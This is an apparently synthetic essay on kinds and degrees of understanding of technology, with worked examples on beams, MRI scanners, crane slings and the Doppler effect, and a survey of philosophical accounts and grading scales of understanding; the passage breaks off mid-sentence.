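# Kinds and Degrees of Understanding of Technology, and Why They Are Hard to Define

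## What does it mean to say that a technology is understood?

To understand a technology is to know how a device or process behaves and what makes it behave that way. The word "understanding" covers at least three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others, although engineers, doctors and regulators often speak of understanding as a single thing that a person has or lacks.

A pendulum clock can be understood in three ways. After ten years, its owner knows that it loses about a minute a week and stops if nobody winds it. This is empirical knowledge, which means knowing from trials or use that something works without being able to explain why. A clockmaker can explain that a falling weight drives the wheels, that a catch called the escapement lets them advance one step at each swing and gives the pendulum a small push, and that the wheels move the hands according to the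 number of swings. This is mechanistic understanding, which means knowing the parts of a system, what each does, and how together they produce its behaviour. A physicist can calculate from the laws of motion and the strength of gravity that a pendulum one metre long takes almost exactly two seconds to swing out and back. This is first-principles understanding, which means being able to derive a system's behaviour from general laws and its design before observing it.

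The differences show in how people answer what-if questions, which are questions about how a system would behave if its design or circumstances changed. Suppose the owner moves the clock to a house high in the mountains, where gravity is slightly weaker. The physicist can say that it will run slow, and by how much. The clockmaker can say what would happen if a wheel lost a tooth. The owner can only try it and see. The physicist may never have heard of an escapement, so the three kinds of knowledge can't be ranked so that each includes the one below.

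This division is a working scheme with no agreed definition behind it. Even the word "mechanism" has no settled meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the philosopher Stuart Glennan offered what was arguably the first modern definition in 1996, and several more followed within a decade, each with its own commitments. The same entry says that philosophers in this field have mostly stopped looking for necessary and sufficient conditions and instead describe how scientists use the word. Engineers use different divisions. *Bridging data and theory* (Pickles, Xiouras and colleagues, 2026), a review of how drug makers model crystallisation, describes mechanistic models as "based on first principles", which merges the clockmaker's knowledge with the physicist's. Some of the models it calls mechanistic also rely on empirical laws for how fast crystals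 form and grow.

### Experience and art in Aristotle

The contrast between knowing that something is so and knowing why goes back at least to the opening chapter of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which distinguishes experience (*empeiria*) from art or craft (*techne*). A healer who remembers that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others with a certain disease has experience. Art requires the judgment that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious people burning with fever. People with experience "know that the thing is so, but do not know why", while those with art know the cause.

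Aristotle wrote that in practice experience seems in no way inferior to theory, and that people with experience succeed more often than people with theory alone, because a physician treats a particular person, such as Callias, and not mankind in general. But he considered people who understand the theory wiser, and he took their ability to teach as an outward sign of their knowledge.

Something like first-principles understanding appears in Aristotle as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* explains that scientific knowledge (*episteme*) in the strict sense meant demonstration from first principles about things that cannot be otherwise. Geometry was the usual example. Medicine fell short of that standard because its causes usually, but not always, produce their effects. Aristotle nevertheless called medicine *episteme* in several places, so he did not keep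 the categories strictly separate.

Aristotle's contrast between experience and art fits modern cases badly in two ways. First, he did not separate generalising about a class of patients from knowing the cause, whereas a modern clinical trial can show that a drug helps a class of patients when nobody knows why. Second, his term "bilious" belongs to a theory of bodily humours that medicine has since abandoned, so the healer with the art could give a reason and teach it to students even though it was false.

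### A steel beam

Beams are about as well understood as any technology, and even there the kinds of knowledge do not come apart cleanly. A cantilever is a beam held rigidly at one end and free at the other, like the joist under a balcony. If a load F hangs from the free end, the tip sinks by

δ = FL³ / (3EI)

Here L is the length of the beam. E is the elastic modulus of the material, which measures how strongly it resists stretching. I is the second moment of area, which depends only on the shape and size of the cross-section. Suppose a steel beam is 2 m long, with E = 200 GPa and I = 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴ (roughly that of a rolled I-section 16 cm deep), and a load of 1000 N, about the weight of a large man, hangs from its tip. The tip sinks by 1000 × 2³ / (3 × 200 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁻⁶) metres, or about 1.7 mm.

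To derive the formula, engineers picture the steel beam as a bundle of lengthwise fibres. When the beam bends downwards, the fibres along the top stretch and those along the bottom shorten, while a layer in between keeps its length. If the beam curves with radius R, a fibre at distance z from the unstretched layer changes length by the proportion z/R. By Hooke's law, which makes stress proportional to stretch, the stress in that fibre is Ez/R. Adding up the turning effect of all the fibres gives a bending moment of EI/R. At a distance x from the wall, the load exerts a moment of F(L − x), so the curvature there, 1/R, must be F(L − x)/(EI). Integrating once along the beam gives its slope, and integrating again gives the distance it has sunk. Since both are zero at the wall, the tip sinks by FL³/(3EI).

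Deriving the formula from elasticity theory takes first-principles understanding. The explanation in terms of stretched and compressed fibres is mechanistic. The value of E is empirical. Somebody measured it by pulling steel bars in a testing machine, and the engineer reads it from a table. Without that value, the engineer can't use the formula to get a result in millimetres. This one short calculation therefore uses all three kinds of knowledge, which is the first sign that they are hard to separate.

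The mixing extends beyond E. Hooke's law began as an observation about springs. The derivation also assumes that flat cross-sections stay flat as the beam bends. This is nearly true of a slender beam but less true of a stubby one, where shear adds a deflection that the formula omits. For a straight, uniform beam more than ten times as long as it is deep, under loads small enough for the steel to spring back, engineers expect the calculated deflection to be within about 5 per cent of the real one.

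Engineers sometimes combine different kinds of understanding on purpose. One example, reviewed by Pickles and colleagues, is Dong and colleagues' model of benzophenone crystallising out of solution. Its mechanistic core is a set of equations that track a population of crystals as they form and grow. The rates of formation and growth, however, come from a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers a computer adjusts until the output fits the data, in this case data from 20 to 26 experimental runs. The predicted crystal sizes deviated from the measured ones by 5.29 per cent with conventional rate formulas, which were also fitted to data, and by 1.1 per cent with the network. It is unknown how the model performs outside the range of those runs. Chemists can now predict crystal sizes better within that range, but they have no better account of why the crystals grow as fast as they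 do.

### Who understands what, at which level, and for what purpose

The question about the crystals has no single answer because it doesn't specify who understands, which feature of the crystals they understand, at which level of description, and for what purpose. Most sentences of the form "we understand X" leave out the same details.

Whether a technology is understood depends partly on who is supposed to understand it. An engineer who copies the cantilever formula from a handbook can get the right deflection without being able to derive the formula. The profession understands why it holds, but that engineer may not. No one person can understand the whole of something as large as an airliner. Thousands of specialists each know a part, and a manufacturer that claims to understand its aircraft is referring to their combined knowledge, together with the drawings and test records they share.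 The company loses some of that knowledge when the specialists retire.

The formula also predicts only how far the beam sags under a steady load. It doesn't predict how fast the steel will rust, or how many million loadings it will take before a crack starts at the weld. For those, the same engineer relies much more on test results. The claim "we understand steel beams" can therefore be true for stiffness but much less so for fatigue.

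A level of description is the amount of detail at which someone describes a system, such as atoms, components, algorithm or overall function. Steel consists of small crystal grains, and the fibre in the derivation is an imaginary strip that suits the level of detail in beam theory. A metallurgist would describe the same beam in terms of its crystals and their defects, and an architect would describe it as a line on a plan with a certain stiffness. Each account can be correct, and a complete account at one level may contain no information about the next. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn that readers easily confuse levels of mechanism with differences of size, of scientific discipline and of complexity.

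How well a technology needs to be understood depends on the purpose. Building codes commonly limit deflection to a fraction of the span, for instance 1/400 or 1/600. For a span of two metres those limits are 5 mm and 3.3 mm, so a beam with a calculated deflection of 1.7 mm passes both, even if the calculation is off by 5 per cent. For a physicist who wants to mount a mirror on the same beam and know its position to a hundredth of a millimetre, the same formula does not provide a good enough understanding of the beam. *The Future of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sciences* makes a similar point about models of drug production. A rough qualitative model can be sufficient for learning how a process responds to its settings, but scaling the process up or moving it to other equipment requires a model that represents reality accurately.

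With the gaps filled, the claim about beams might be that a structural engineer with standard tables can predict, to within about 5 per cent, how far a slender steel cantilever will sink under a steady load that does not permanently bend it, and that this is accurate enough for designing a balcony. This is a much smaller claim than "we understand steel beams", but it has the advantage that somebody could check it.

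### Why a safety decision needs a test

An operational definition gives the test for deciding whether, or how far, a term applies. The idea owes its name to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who built apparatus that reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than any produced before. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he later argued, in 1927, that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by timing light are different operations, so strictly they give two concepts of length. Scientists may use one name for both as long as the methods agree wherever both apply.

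Most philosophers now regard that doctrine as extreme. A safety rule needs only an agreed test, and its writers can admit that the test does not capture the whole concept. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) showed in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* why even this is hard, using the example of a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". An inspector would need to know whether that means half by weight, and if so at what humidity; whether a blanket passes if its bottom half is wool and its top half something else; and how many pieces to cut out, from where, and how much they may differ. Deming held that "safe" and "reliable" raise the same problem, and that a standard of safety has no meaning for business or law until it is stated in statistical terms.

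"Understood" is at least as hard to define in a rule as "wool". A rule that the operator of a chemical plant must understand its reactor would have to specify whether the night-shift supervisor must understand it or whether a consultant's understanding is enough. It would also have to specify which what-if questions that person must answer, who chooses them, and how wrong the answers may be. Without these details, two honest inspectors can visit the same plant and disagree, and the company cannot know in advance what it must do to comply. The regulator has to allow or forbid the plant by a deadline, while people who stand to gain or lose are watching, and may have to defend the decision in court.

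Aristotle proposed an early test of understanding when he called the ability to teach a sign of knowledge, but a confident teacher of the four humours, a false theory of disease, would have passed it. Someone who has memorised the cantilever formula could pass a test of prediction by calculating how far a steel beam will bend, without knowing anything about what happens inside the steel. A regulator who picks one of these tests is also choosing which kind of understanding to require, so it matters which kind, if any, makes a technology safer.

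Deming argued that no statistical method can extend a test result to higher voltages, other climates or longer use than the trial included. Only knowledge of the subject matter, he argued, can justify doing so. A large airline had written to him that, by the time certain aircraft entered service, nine of them would have completed 1250 hours of testing "under all conditions". Deming asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. The knowledge required need not be deep theory. In his work for a railway that hauled iron ore, two years of measurements on loaded trains were useful because the engineers and accountants were confident that the next years would be much the same.

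Many people also assume that the less anyone understands a technology, the more dangerous it is. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) sets out an argument about artificial intelligence that uses this premise. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner workings they do not know or choose to ignore. Aristotle's experienced healer, who cures more patients than the theorist does, is a reason to doubt the premise. Similarly, a bridge that has carried traffic for a century may be no more dangerous than one that opens next week, even if engineers have calculated every stress in the new bridge and nobody can calculate the stresses in the old one.

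## What does understanding a device consist in?

Philosophers have written much more about understanding nature than about understanding machines, so one of the few detailed accounts of what it means to understand a technology adapts a theory of scientific understanding. In this account, understanding something is the ability to use what one knows about it. Someone who only knows facts about it may only be able to repeat them. This kind of account appeals to people who write safety rules, because an examiner can test an ability.

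### De Regt's two criteria

The underlying theory comes from the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. It has two criteria, which de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues restate and revise in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026).

Under the first criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. De Regt defines intelligibility as the value scientists attach to the qualities that make a theory easier to use. Ease of use matters because a theory explains a particular case only once somebody has built a model of that case. The modeller has to decide what to simplify and what to ignore, and neither the theory nor the data settles those decisions. For the steel cantilever, the modeller chose to picture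 the steel as lengthwise fibres and to leave out shear.

The second criterion is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. An engineer for whom beam theory is intelligible can see at once that a longer cantilever will sag much more under the same load, and that a plank is stiffer on its edge than on its flat side. Someone who can only put numbers into the formula has to calculate each case to find this out.

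A theory that passes this test is intelligible, but one that fails may still be intelligible, since there may be other tests. Intelligibility also depends on who is using the theory. Many physicists find a theory easier to use if they can visualise it, but others manage with mathematics alone.

De Regt developed the criteria mainly from the history of physics. When he and his colleagues compared nine disciplines, they found that neuroscientists, for example, build models with almost no fundamental theory behind them. They therefore proposed that an explanation should involve an intelligible "representation", which can be a model as well as a theory. This broader requirement suits engineering better. Engineers often use finite element software, which calculates the stresses in a structure and displays them as colours. From the picture, they can work out which parts are critical without doing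 the exact calculation themselves.

### From theories to machines

In *Technological Understanding* (2025, published in *Synthese* in March 2026), De Jong and De Haro extend De Regt's criteria to technology. They start from an analogy between theories and artefacts, which are objects designed for a function. A scientist uses a theory to explain a phenomenon, and an engineer or operator uses an artefact to achieve a practical aim. Both use a tool, and both need the cognitive skill of seeing what it will do. De Jong and De Haro use the analogy to develop their idea and do not claim that it is a proof.

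They first break the artefact into a physical structure X, a physical phenomenon P that the structure produces, and a direct aim a that the phenomenon achieves, written t = ⟨X, P, a⟩. The artefact also serves an ultimate aim A, which lies outside it.

Their main example is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which produces pictures of the inside of the body. The structure X includes a superconducting magnet, shim coils that even out its field, and gradient coils that make the field vary from place to place. The magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the patient's tissue. A radio pulse disturbs them, and they give off a faint signal. The signal's frequency depends on the local field, so it can be used to work out where the signal came from. A computer turns the signals into an image. The phenomenon P is this image before anyone has interpreted it. The direct aim a is to produce images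 of a specified quality for a doctor to interpret, and the ultimate aim A is to examine organs and tissues without cutting into the body.

Separating the two aims is useful because a machine can achieve one and fail at the other. A scanner may produce images that meet every specification and still not help a doctor find a certain disease. The ultimate aim can also change while the machine stays the same.

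De Jong and De Haro then propose the criterion that an aim is technologically understood if people can achieve it by using a technological artefact. Strictly speaking, people understand the aim rather than the artefact, just as scientists in De Regt's theory understand the phenomenon rather than the theory. The aim of non-invasive examination is understood because MRI scanners achieve it. The aim of speeding up drug discovery with quantum computers was not yet understood when they wrote, because nobody had built a large and reliable enough machine, although physicists already understood the quantum phenomena it would use.

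Their other criterion is that an artefact is intelligible to a person, in a given context, if that person can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without doing so. An MRI scanner is intelligible in this sense to a radiologist but not to most patients. The radiologist can foresee how a change in the magnetic fields or radio pulses will alter the image, and which settings will distinguish one soft tissue from another, without running every possible scan.

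De Regt's first criterion requires an explanation, but de Jong and De Haro's criterion for technological understanding requires only success. Taken alone, it would count the aim of curing a fever as understood once a healer had a pill that worked, even if nobody knew why it worked. De Jong and De Haro try to prevent this in two ways. They hold that every technology rests on some explanation, if only an implicit one, which is a disputable historical claim. They also require the artefact to be intelligible to its user. If the historical claim is false, only the intelligibility requirement is left to rule out cases like the pill, and whether it does so depends on how an examiner tests for intelligibility.

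### Operation, design and innovation

A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to repair it. The follow-up paper *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) therefore distinguishes three types of technological understanding by whether the aim and the artefact are already fixed. In operation, both are fixed, and the person has to use the artefact. In design, the aim is fixed, and the person has to come up with an artefact that achieves it. In innovation, both are open, and the person has to connect a need with something that technology could do.

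They propose testing each type with its own set of what-if questions. Their examples include how the weather affects a car's braking, whether a blue laser would make a measuring machine more accurate than a red one, and what self-driving vehicles could do for public transport in congested cities. The table applies the same approach to an MRI scanner.

| Type | What the person must foresee | What-if question about an MRI scanner |
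|---|---|---|
| Operation | How circumstances affect the artefact's performance and how to use it | What if the patient moves during the scan? |
| Design | How changes inside the artefact affect its performance | What if the main magnet were twice as strong? |
| Innovation | How well the artefact suits a certain aim | What if a grower wanted to find bruises inside fruit? |

A technician can answer the first question from experience. The image will blur, and a faster scan may help. Answering the second requires knowledge of the physics. The signal would become roughly twice as strong, but the same radio pulses would heat the patient's tissue about four times as much. Answering the third requires knowing what the scanner can detect and what growers need, but not necessarily how the coils work. Food researchers have adapted MRI to assess food quality.

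The types overlap in practice. They classify people by what they do with a device, not by whether their knowledge of it is empirical, mechanistic or from first principles. The owner of a pendulum clock can therefore have operational understanding from experience alone, and a clockmaker can have it from knowing the parts. Both would pass a test that covered only how to keep the clock running.

### Where the what-if test comes from

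The what-if test goes back to the American philosopher James Woodward, who argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation has to show how the outcome would change if somebody intervened on its causes. For example, a falling barometer needle is a good predictor of a storm, but pushing the needle down will not bring one. Someone who knows only that the two go together can therefore predict the storm but cannot explain it.

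The philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), turned this idea about explanation into a measure of understanding. In their view, a person understands a phenomenon if they can make correct what-if inferences about it, and the number and precision of those inferences determine how much they understand. They give two reasons for defining understanding by performance. People already judge others' understanding by their answers, since nobody can look into another person's mind. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable, and they cite psychological studies in which people overestimated how deeply they understood things.

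In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues (2024) then proposed a test with three levels of question. Questions about facts, such as the charge of the electron, test whether someone has the relevant information. Why-questions test whether they can turn it into an explanation, and what-if questions test whether they can apply the explanation to other circumstances. They want to use the same test for people and artificial intelligence, and they argue that examiners should judge both by what they can do, not how they do it internally.

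De Jong and De Haro use only the what-if questions because they assume that anyone who can answer these can also answer the other two kinds. They also go further than Barman and colleagues by claiming that technological understanding consists in making correct what-if inferences, rather than that correct answers are only a sign of it.

### The crane driver's chart

De Jong and De Haro mention that a crane driver needs to know how the angle of the slings affects how much the crane can safely lift. The example also shows that somebody could pass their test without knowing why any of the answers are right.

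Suppose a load of weight W hangs from a hook by two equal slings, each at an angle θ to the horizontal. If the tension in each sling is T, each pulls upwards with a force of T sin θ. Together they have to hold up the load, so 2T sin θ = W, and therefore

T = W / (2 sin θ)

With a load of 1000 kg, each sling carries the equivalent of 577 kg at 60° but the full 1000 kg at 30°. Riggers commonly use charts of these figures. A driver with a chart can say straight away that slings at 45° will each carry 707 kg, and may do so faster and more reliably than a physicist. The driver can answer every question the chart covers without any idea why flatter slings pull harder.

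The driver can answer what-if questions but not why-questions, which is a problem for the assumption, also made by Barman and colleagues, that people who can answer the first kind can answer the second. De Jong and De Haro would presumably not be satisfied with the driver's knowledge, since they say in a footnote that a person with technological understanding should see why petrol will wreck a diesel engine, not just know that it will. However, their what-if questions would not reveal what the driver lacks. Woodward's emphasis on intervention does not exclude the chart either. If somebody compiled it by hanging loads at different angles and measuring the tension, it records the results of interventions, unlike the barometer.

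### A connected account that is true enough

On a different view, held by the American philosopher Catherine Elgin, the driver lacks a connected account. In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that understanding a subject means grasping a body of ideas that support one another, are responsive to the evidence, and can be used to reason and act. A chart lists separate facts, and adding rows does not connect them.

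Elgin also holds that such an account needs only to be true enough for its purpose, even if parts of it are false. Some safety engineers have since taken up this idea. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the simplification helps people see why pressure rises with temperature. The assumption that flat cross-sections of a beam stay flat is a similar simplification. Barman and colleagues cite Elgin among the philosophers who question whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. They add that if understanding required truth, idealised models, false theories and much of past and present science could not provide any.

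Kuorikoski and Ylikoski insist that understanding requires truth, but only the what-if inferences and the model's account of the relevant dependence have to be correct. The model's other assumptions may be false as long as they make no difference to that dependence. Both views allow an engineer to assume flat cross-sections when calculating how far a slender beam will bend. The greater difference is that Elgin judges the account as a whole, while Kuorikoski and Ylikoski judge the inferences a person can draw. The driver with a chart therefore gets some credit for understanding from them and little or none from Elgin.

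Elgin's view is harder to turn into a rule. The rule's writers would have to state the purpose for which an account must be true enough, and how large an error is acceptable for that purpose. An examiner would also have to find out whether a candidate's ideas are connected, most obviously by asking what-if and why questions.

### A model that compresses

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, would say that the driver lacks a mental model. In their view, a person understands a domain if they have an internal model of how its parts depend on one another, and this model lets them predict and compress information about the domain. Understanding is therefore the basis of one kind of competence, not the competence itself. Competence can also have other sources. Achilles, for example, was formidable in battle mainly because of his strength and reflexes.

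To compress information is to describe it more briefly without losing any of it. Queloz and Beckmann use a measure from information theory. Let L(D) be the length of the raw data, L(M) the length of the model, and L(D|M) the length of whatever still has to be recorded once the model is known. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

A chart for 100 loads and every whole angle from 30° to 90° has 6100 entries. The formula for T replaces them with one line. If the entries are measurements, then besides the formula we only need to record how far each one differs from the calculated value.

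Queloz and Beckmann reject the view, held by some computer scientists and mathematicians, that understanding simply is compression. They compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites the same observations in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but Kepler's laws make it possible to predict where Venus will be, while the shorthand depends only on patterns in the notation. Compression is evidence of understanding the planets only if it comes from patterns in how they move.

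A driver might also memorise the formula, which is very compact. Queloz and Beckmann can answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that a deeper model applies to a wider range of data. Isaac Newton's laws cover moons and comets as well as planets, so they give a deeper understanding than Kepler's. Similarly, the principle that the forces on a hanging load must balance covers many arrangements for which the formula for two equal slings gives the wrong answer.

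This view conflicts with Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's. They accept that a mental model may be necessary for understanding, but say that people judge whether the model is correct by how well the person who holds it performs. Queloz and Beckmann reply that observers usually see only a small part of anyone's performance, mostly in routine conditions. Two people with the same record can cope differently with something new, just as a student can get full marks by rote. The disagreement matters for safety mainly because no examiner can ask every possible question.

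Mental models are not directly observable either, so Queloz and Beckmann list signs that a person has one. Accurate predictions, success on hard cases and good answers to what-if questions are on the list, and would also count as signs of understanding on the ability view. Queloz and Beckmann add concise explanation and a pattern in the person's mistakes. Someone with a model tends to go wrong where its assumptions fail, while someone without one goes wrong erratically.

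### How defenders of the ability view can reply

One reply is that the driver does understand, but only a little. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count external tools as part of the reasoner, so the driver and the chart together understand whatever the chart covers. Engineers also look up values such as the elastic modulus of steel in tables, and this is not usually taken to show that they lack understanding. The weakness of this reply is that the driver cannot check the chart. If a misprint gave a lower tension at 30° than at 60°, someone who knew how the forces balance would notice, but a driver who trusted the chart might overload the slings.

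Another reply is to ask harder questions. Suppose the load is heavier at one end, so that one sling hangs at 60° and the other at 30°. The sideways pulls must cancel, and the upward pulls must add up to the weight of the load. For a load of 1000 kg, the steeper sling carries 866 kg and the flatter one 500 kg. A driver who looks up 60° on the chart will expect the steeper sling to carry 577 kg, but the real figure is 50 per cent higher. A sling rated for 700 kg would therefore seem safe but be overloaded.

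A larger chart is possible, but with 61 possible angles for each sling, it would need 3721 entries for a single load. Including ten wind speeds, ten sling lengths and ten materials would raise that to about 3.7 million. No chart that a person could realistically prepare would therefore cover a wide range of unseen questions. This helps the ability view in practice, but only if the questions are varied and secret, because candidates who know which fifty questions are coming need only a table with fifty rows.

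The examiner could also ask the why-questions that de Jong and De Haro left out. These would expose the driver who has only a chart, but a candidate can memorise explanations too.

Defenders could also claim only that answering what-if questions is how people detect understanding, not what understanding is. Verreault-Julien's philosophy thesis, *Understanding With Models*, devotes a chapter to whether Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's view is a definition of understanding or only a way to evaluate it. If it is only a way to evaluate understanding, the driver does not refute it, since any test will sometimes pass someone who lacks what it tests for. De Jong and De Haro could not accept this without giving up their claim that technological understanding consists in correct what-if inferences.

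### Which answers count for more

None of these replies settles how to add up the answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure understanding by the number and precision of a person's correct inferences, but an examiner can add questions indefinitely by asking about 45°, then 45.1°, then 45.2°. De Jong and De Haro count both the number of questions and their complexity, meaning how specific they are. A question about the tension at exactly 47° is more specific than one about what happens if the ground under the crane gives way, but the second is far more important for safety.

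The choice of weights can greatly change the result. Suppose a test for crane drivers has 95 routine questions and 5 about emergencies. One driver gets all the routine questions right and all the emergency questions wrong. Another gets 90 of the routine questions and all 5 emergency questions right. With equal weights, both score 95 per cent. If each emergency question counts ten times as much as a routine one, the first driver scores 66 per cent and the second 97 per cent.

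Kuorikoski and Ylikoski acknowledge that some gains in understanding are worth more than others, and say that people should concentrate on what is theoretically or practically important. They also list several qualities of a good explanation, such as precision and ease of use, and note that improving one often makes another worse. De Jong and De Haro leave the choice of questions to the context and the person's role. Neither pair explains how to weigh these things against each other, and there may be no general way to do it, because importance depends on the purpose. De Regt and colleagues give an example from the study of accidents, where models that trace a single chain of causes are suitable for assigning blame, while models that include interactions across a whole system are better for preventing the next accident.

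A safety regulator could base the weights on how likely each situation is and how much harm a wrong answer would cause. This works for known dangers, such as a load that is heavier at one end, but not for a failure nobody has foreseen, because the examiner will not have written a question about it.

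## Can understanding be put on a scale?

Some writers describe a few grades of understanding and ask which description fits, instead of adding up answers to what-if questions. In 1994 Roger Bohn, who studies manufacturing, proposed eight grades for a factory's knowledge of its process. In 2010 Silas Barta, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed four for a person's understanding of a subject. Both scales rise from ignorance, but they can rank the same two bakers in opposite orders.

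### Barta's four levels

In *Understanding your understanding* (2010), Barta set out the levels so that people who disagreed about whether they understood something could say more precisely what they meant. Barta also warns of the mistakes people tend to make at each level. A commenter illustrated the levels with the sound of a racing car, which is higher in pitch as the car approaches and lower as it drives away.

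At Level 0, "Guessing the Teacher's Password", a person knows the right words but expects nothing in particular. They explain a change in pitch by saying "that's because of the Doppler effect", but would be no more surprised if the pitch had changed the other way. Barta does not count this as understanding and tells readers to watch for scientific terms they use that don't help them predict anything.

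At Level 1, "Shut up and Calculate", a person predicts correctly but treats the subject as a separate world with its own rules. For the racing car, they might use the formula

f = f₀ (v + vᵣ) / (v + vₛ)

Here f₀ is the true pitch of the engine, v is the speed of sound, vᵣ is the speed at which the listener moves towards the car, and vₛ is the speed at which the car moves away from the listener. If sound travels at 340 m/s and the car approaches a stationary spectator at 80 m/s, vₛ is −80 and the spectator hears 1.31 times the true pitch, then 0.81 times once the car has passed. Someone can do this calculation without any idea why movement should change a sound. Barta considers Level 1 a big accomplishment, but warns people not to become proud of not knowing how the subject relates to everything else.

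Level 2, "Entangled Truths", requires a person's model of a subject to connect to their models of other subjects, so that they can use what they know about one to work out facts about another. Someone at this level can explain that an approaching car partly catches up with its own sound waves, so the waves reach the listener closer together, and that something similar happens with light. The danger at this level is assuming that two things work the same way because they look alike.

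People at Level 3, "Truly Part of You", would rediscover their model if they lost it. They may not remember the Doppler formula, but they can derive it. Barta warns them about hindsight bias, because people who already know an answer easily believe they would have found it themselves.

Barta had run into this problem at school. After a lesson on the Doppler effect, Barta and some friends knew the equation and little else. The friends called this complete understanding, but Barta said they didn't understand it.

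### Regenerating lost knowledge

Barta named Level 3 after Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Truly Part Of You*. Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, suggests asking of any belief, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" Someone who believes that light is waves just because a physicist said so could get the belief back only by asking a physicist again.

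The test becomes stricter the more a person has forgotten. Yudkowsky expects that he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again after forgetting every proof of it. It is harder to say whether someone who had forgotten the theorem itself would notice that there was anything to prove, and harder still to say whether they would reinvent the idea of proof.

Being able to regenerate knowledge also helps people repair things. In Yudkowsky's example, a shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who has learned only the routine won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident. Nor will a crane driver who relies on a chart know what to do if the chart has a misprint.

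No examiner can delete knowledge from a candidate's mind, so people have to imagine the deletion, and hindsight bias affects that kind of judgement. Commenters on Barta's post suggested the more practical test of whether someone can guide a beginner through building the knowledge from nothing. One had spent an afternoon teaching factorisation to a boy who disliked mathematics, and found that "find the common factor" was several steps. This test is stricter than Aristotle's test of being able to teach, because the teacher has to supply whatever the pupil lacks.

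Other commenters objected that Level 3 has no clear boundary. Given unlimited time, anyone with sound scientific methods might rediscover almost anything, yet many physicists in the 1910s had the methods and the data, and only one found general relativity. Someone whose knowledge was all deleted could recover none of it. Barta replied that one can still describe people by how deep a deletion they could recover from. That would make Level 3 a scale of its own rather than a single step.

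### Gears and mechanisms

*Gears in understanding* (2017), by another LessWrong writer, Valentine, proposes three tests for the kind of model that Yudkowsky had in mind. It begins with a row of gears in a box that hides all but the first and the last. If somebody turns the first gear anticlockwise, the last could turn either way. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so in a simple row the last gear would turn clockwise if the number of hidden gears were even and anticlockwise if it were odd.

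LessWrong's *Gears level*, a reference page on the idea, lists the tests:

- Does the model predict anything and, if the prediction failed, how much else could one infer from the failure?
- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one of its variables has a different value?
- If one forgot the value of a variable, could one work it out from the rest of the model?

A model of the closed box does badly on all three. Suppose someone removes the lid and counts four hidden gears. Given that count, the last gear has to turn clockwise, and anyone who forgot its direction could work it out again. If it turned anticlockwise, the observer would know to look for a broken tooth or a gear they had missed.

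The title of another LessWrong post, from December 2021, asks whether "gears-level" is just a synonym for "mechanistic". For machines it very nearly is, since anyone who understands a clock as a clockmaker does will pass the three tests. A commenter offered one reading that would make the two words equivalent, which is that a model has gears if it includes each step in a chain of causes.

Arithmetic provides the best reason for distinguishing "gears" from "mechanistic" understanding. Valentine describes a pupil who carries the 1 in an addition because the teacher said so. When adding 17 and 25, the pupil knows what to write but not that 7 and 5 make one ten and two ones. A pupil who knows this has gears in Valentine's sense, although a sum has no physical parts. The term can also be narrower than "mechanistic", since someone could name every part of an engine but describe the connections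 so loosely that any behaviour would fit the account.

Valentine admitted to having no precise definition. The commenter who asked for one offered four possible readings, including how far a model predicts a single outcome and how well its user understands the way it simplifies reality. A model can meet the first without the second, because the Doppler formula predicts a single pitch without including any of the steps that produce it. The gears tests are therefore useful for finding gaps in an explanation, but they don't produce a score.

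### Bohn's eight stages

In *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge* (1994), Bohn examines why factories improve. He reports that semiconductor companies routinely raise the share of a production line's chips that are usable from below 40 per cent to above 80 per cent over several years, with very little new investment. The American steelmaker Chaparral doubled the output of its original furnace and caster. Bohn's explanation is that the companies did not know enough at the start to run their processes this well.

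Bohn's eight-stage scale grades what a company knows about a variable in its process. He used a simplified example about baking. The table applies the scale to bread, where the variable is the temperature of the dough after mixing, which strongly affects how fast the dough rises.

| Stage | Name | What it means for dough temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete ignorance | The baker doesn't know that it matters, and some batches rise badly for no apparent reason |
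| 2 | Awareness | The baker notices that warm dough rises faster |
| 3 | Measure | The baker puts a thermometer in every batch |
| 4 | Control of the mean | The baker can bring the average to 25 °C, but batches vary widely |
| 5 | Process capability | Nearly every batch is within half a degree of 25 °C |
| 6 | Process characterisation | The baker knows how many minutes each extra degree takes off the rising time |
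| 7 | Know why | The baker has a scientific model of how temperature, salt and sugar together affect yeast |
| 8 | Complete knowledge | The baker can predict the effect of temperature in all conditions |

Bakers often control the temperature with a rule of thumb for the water:

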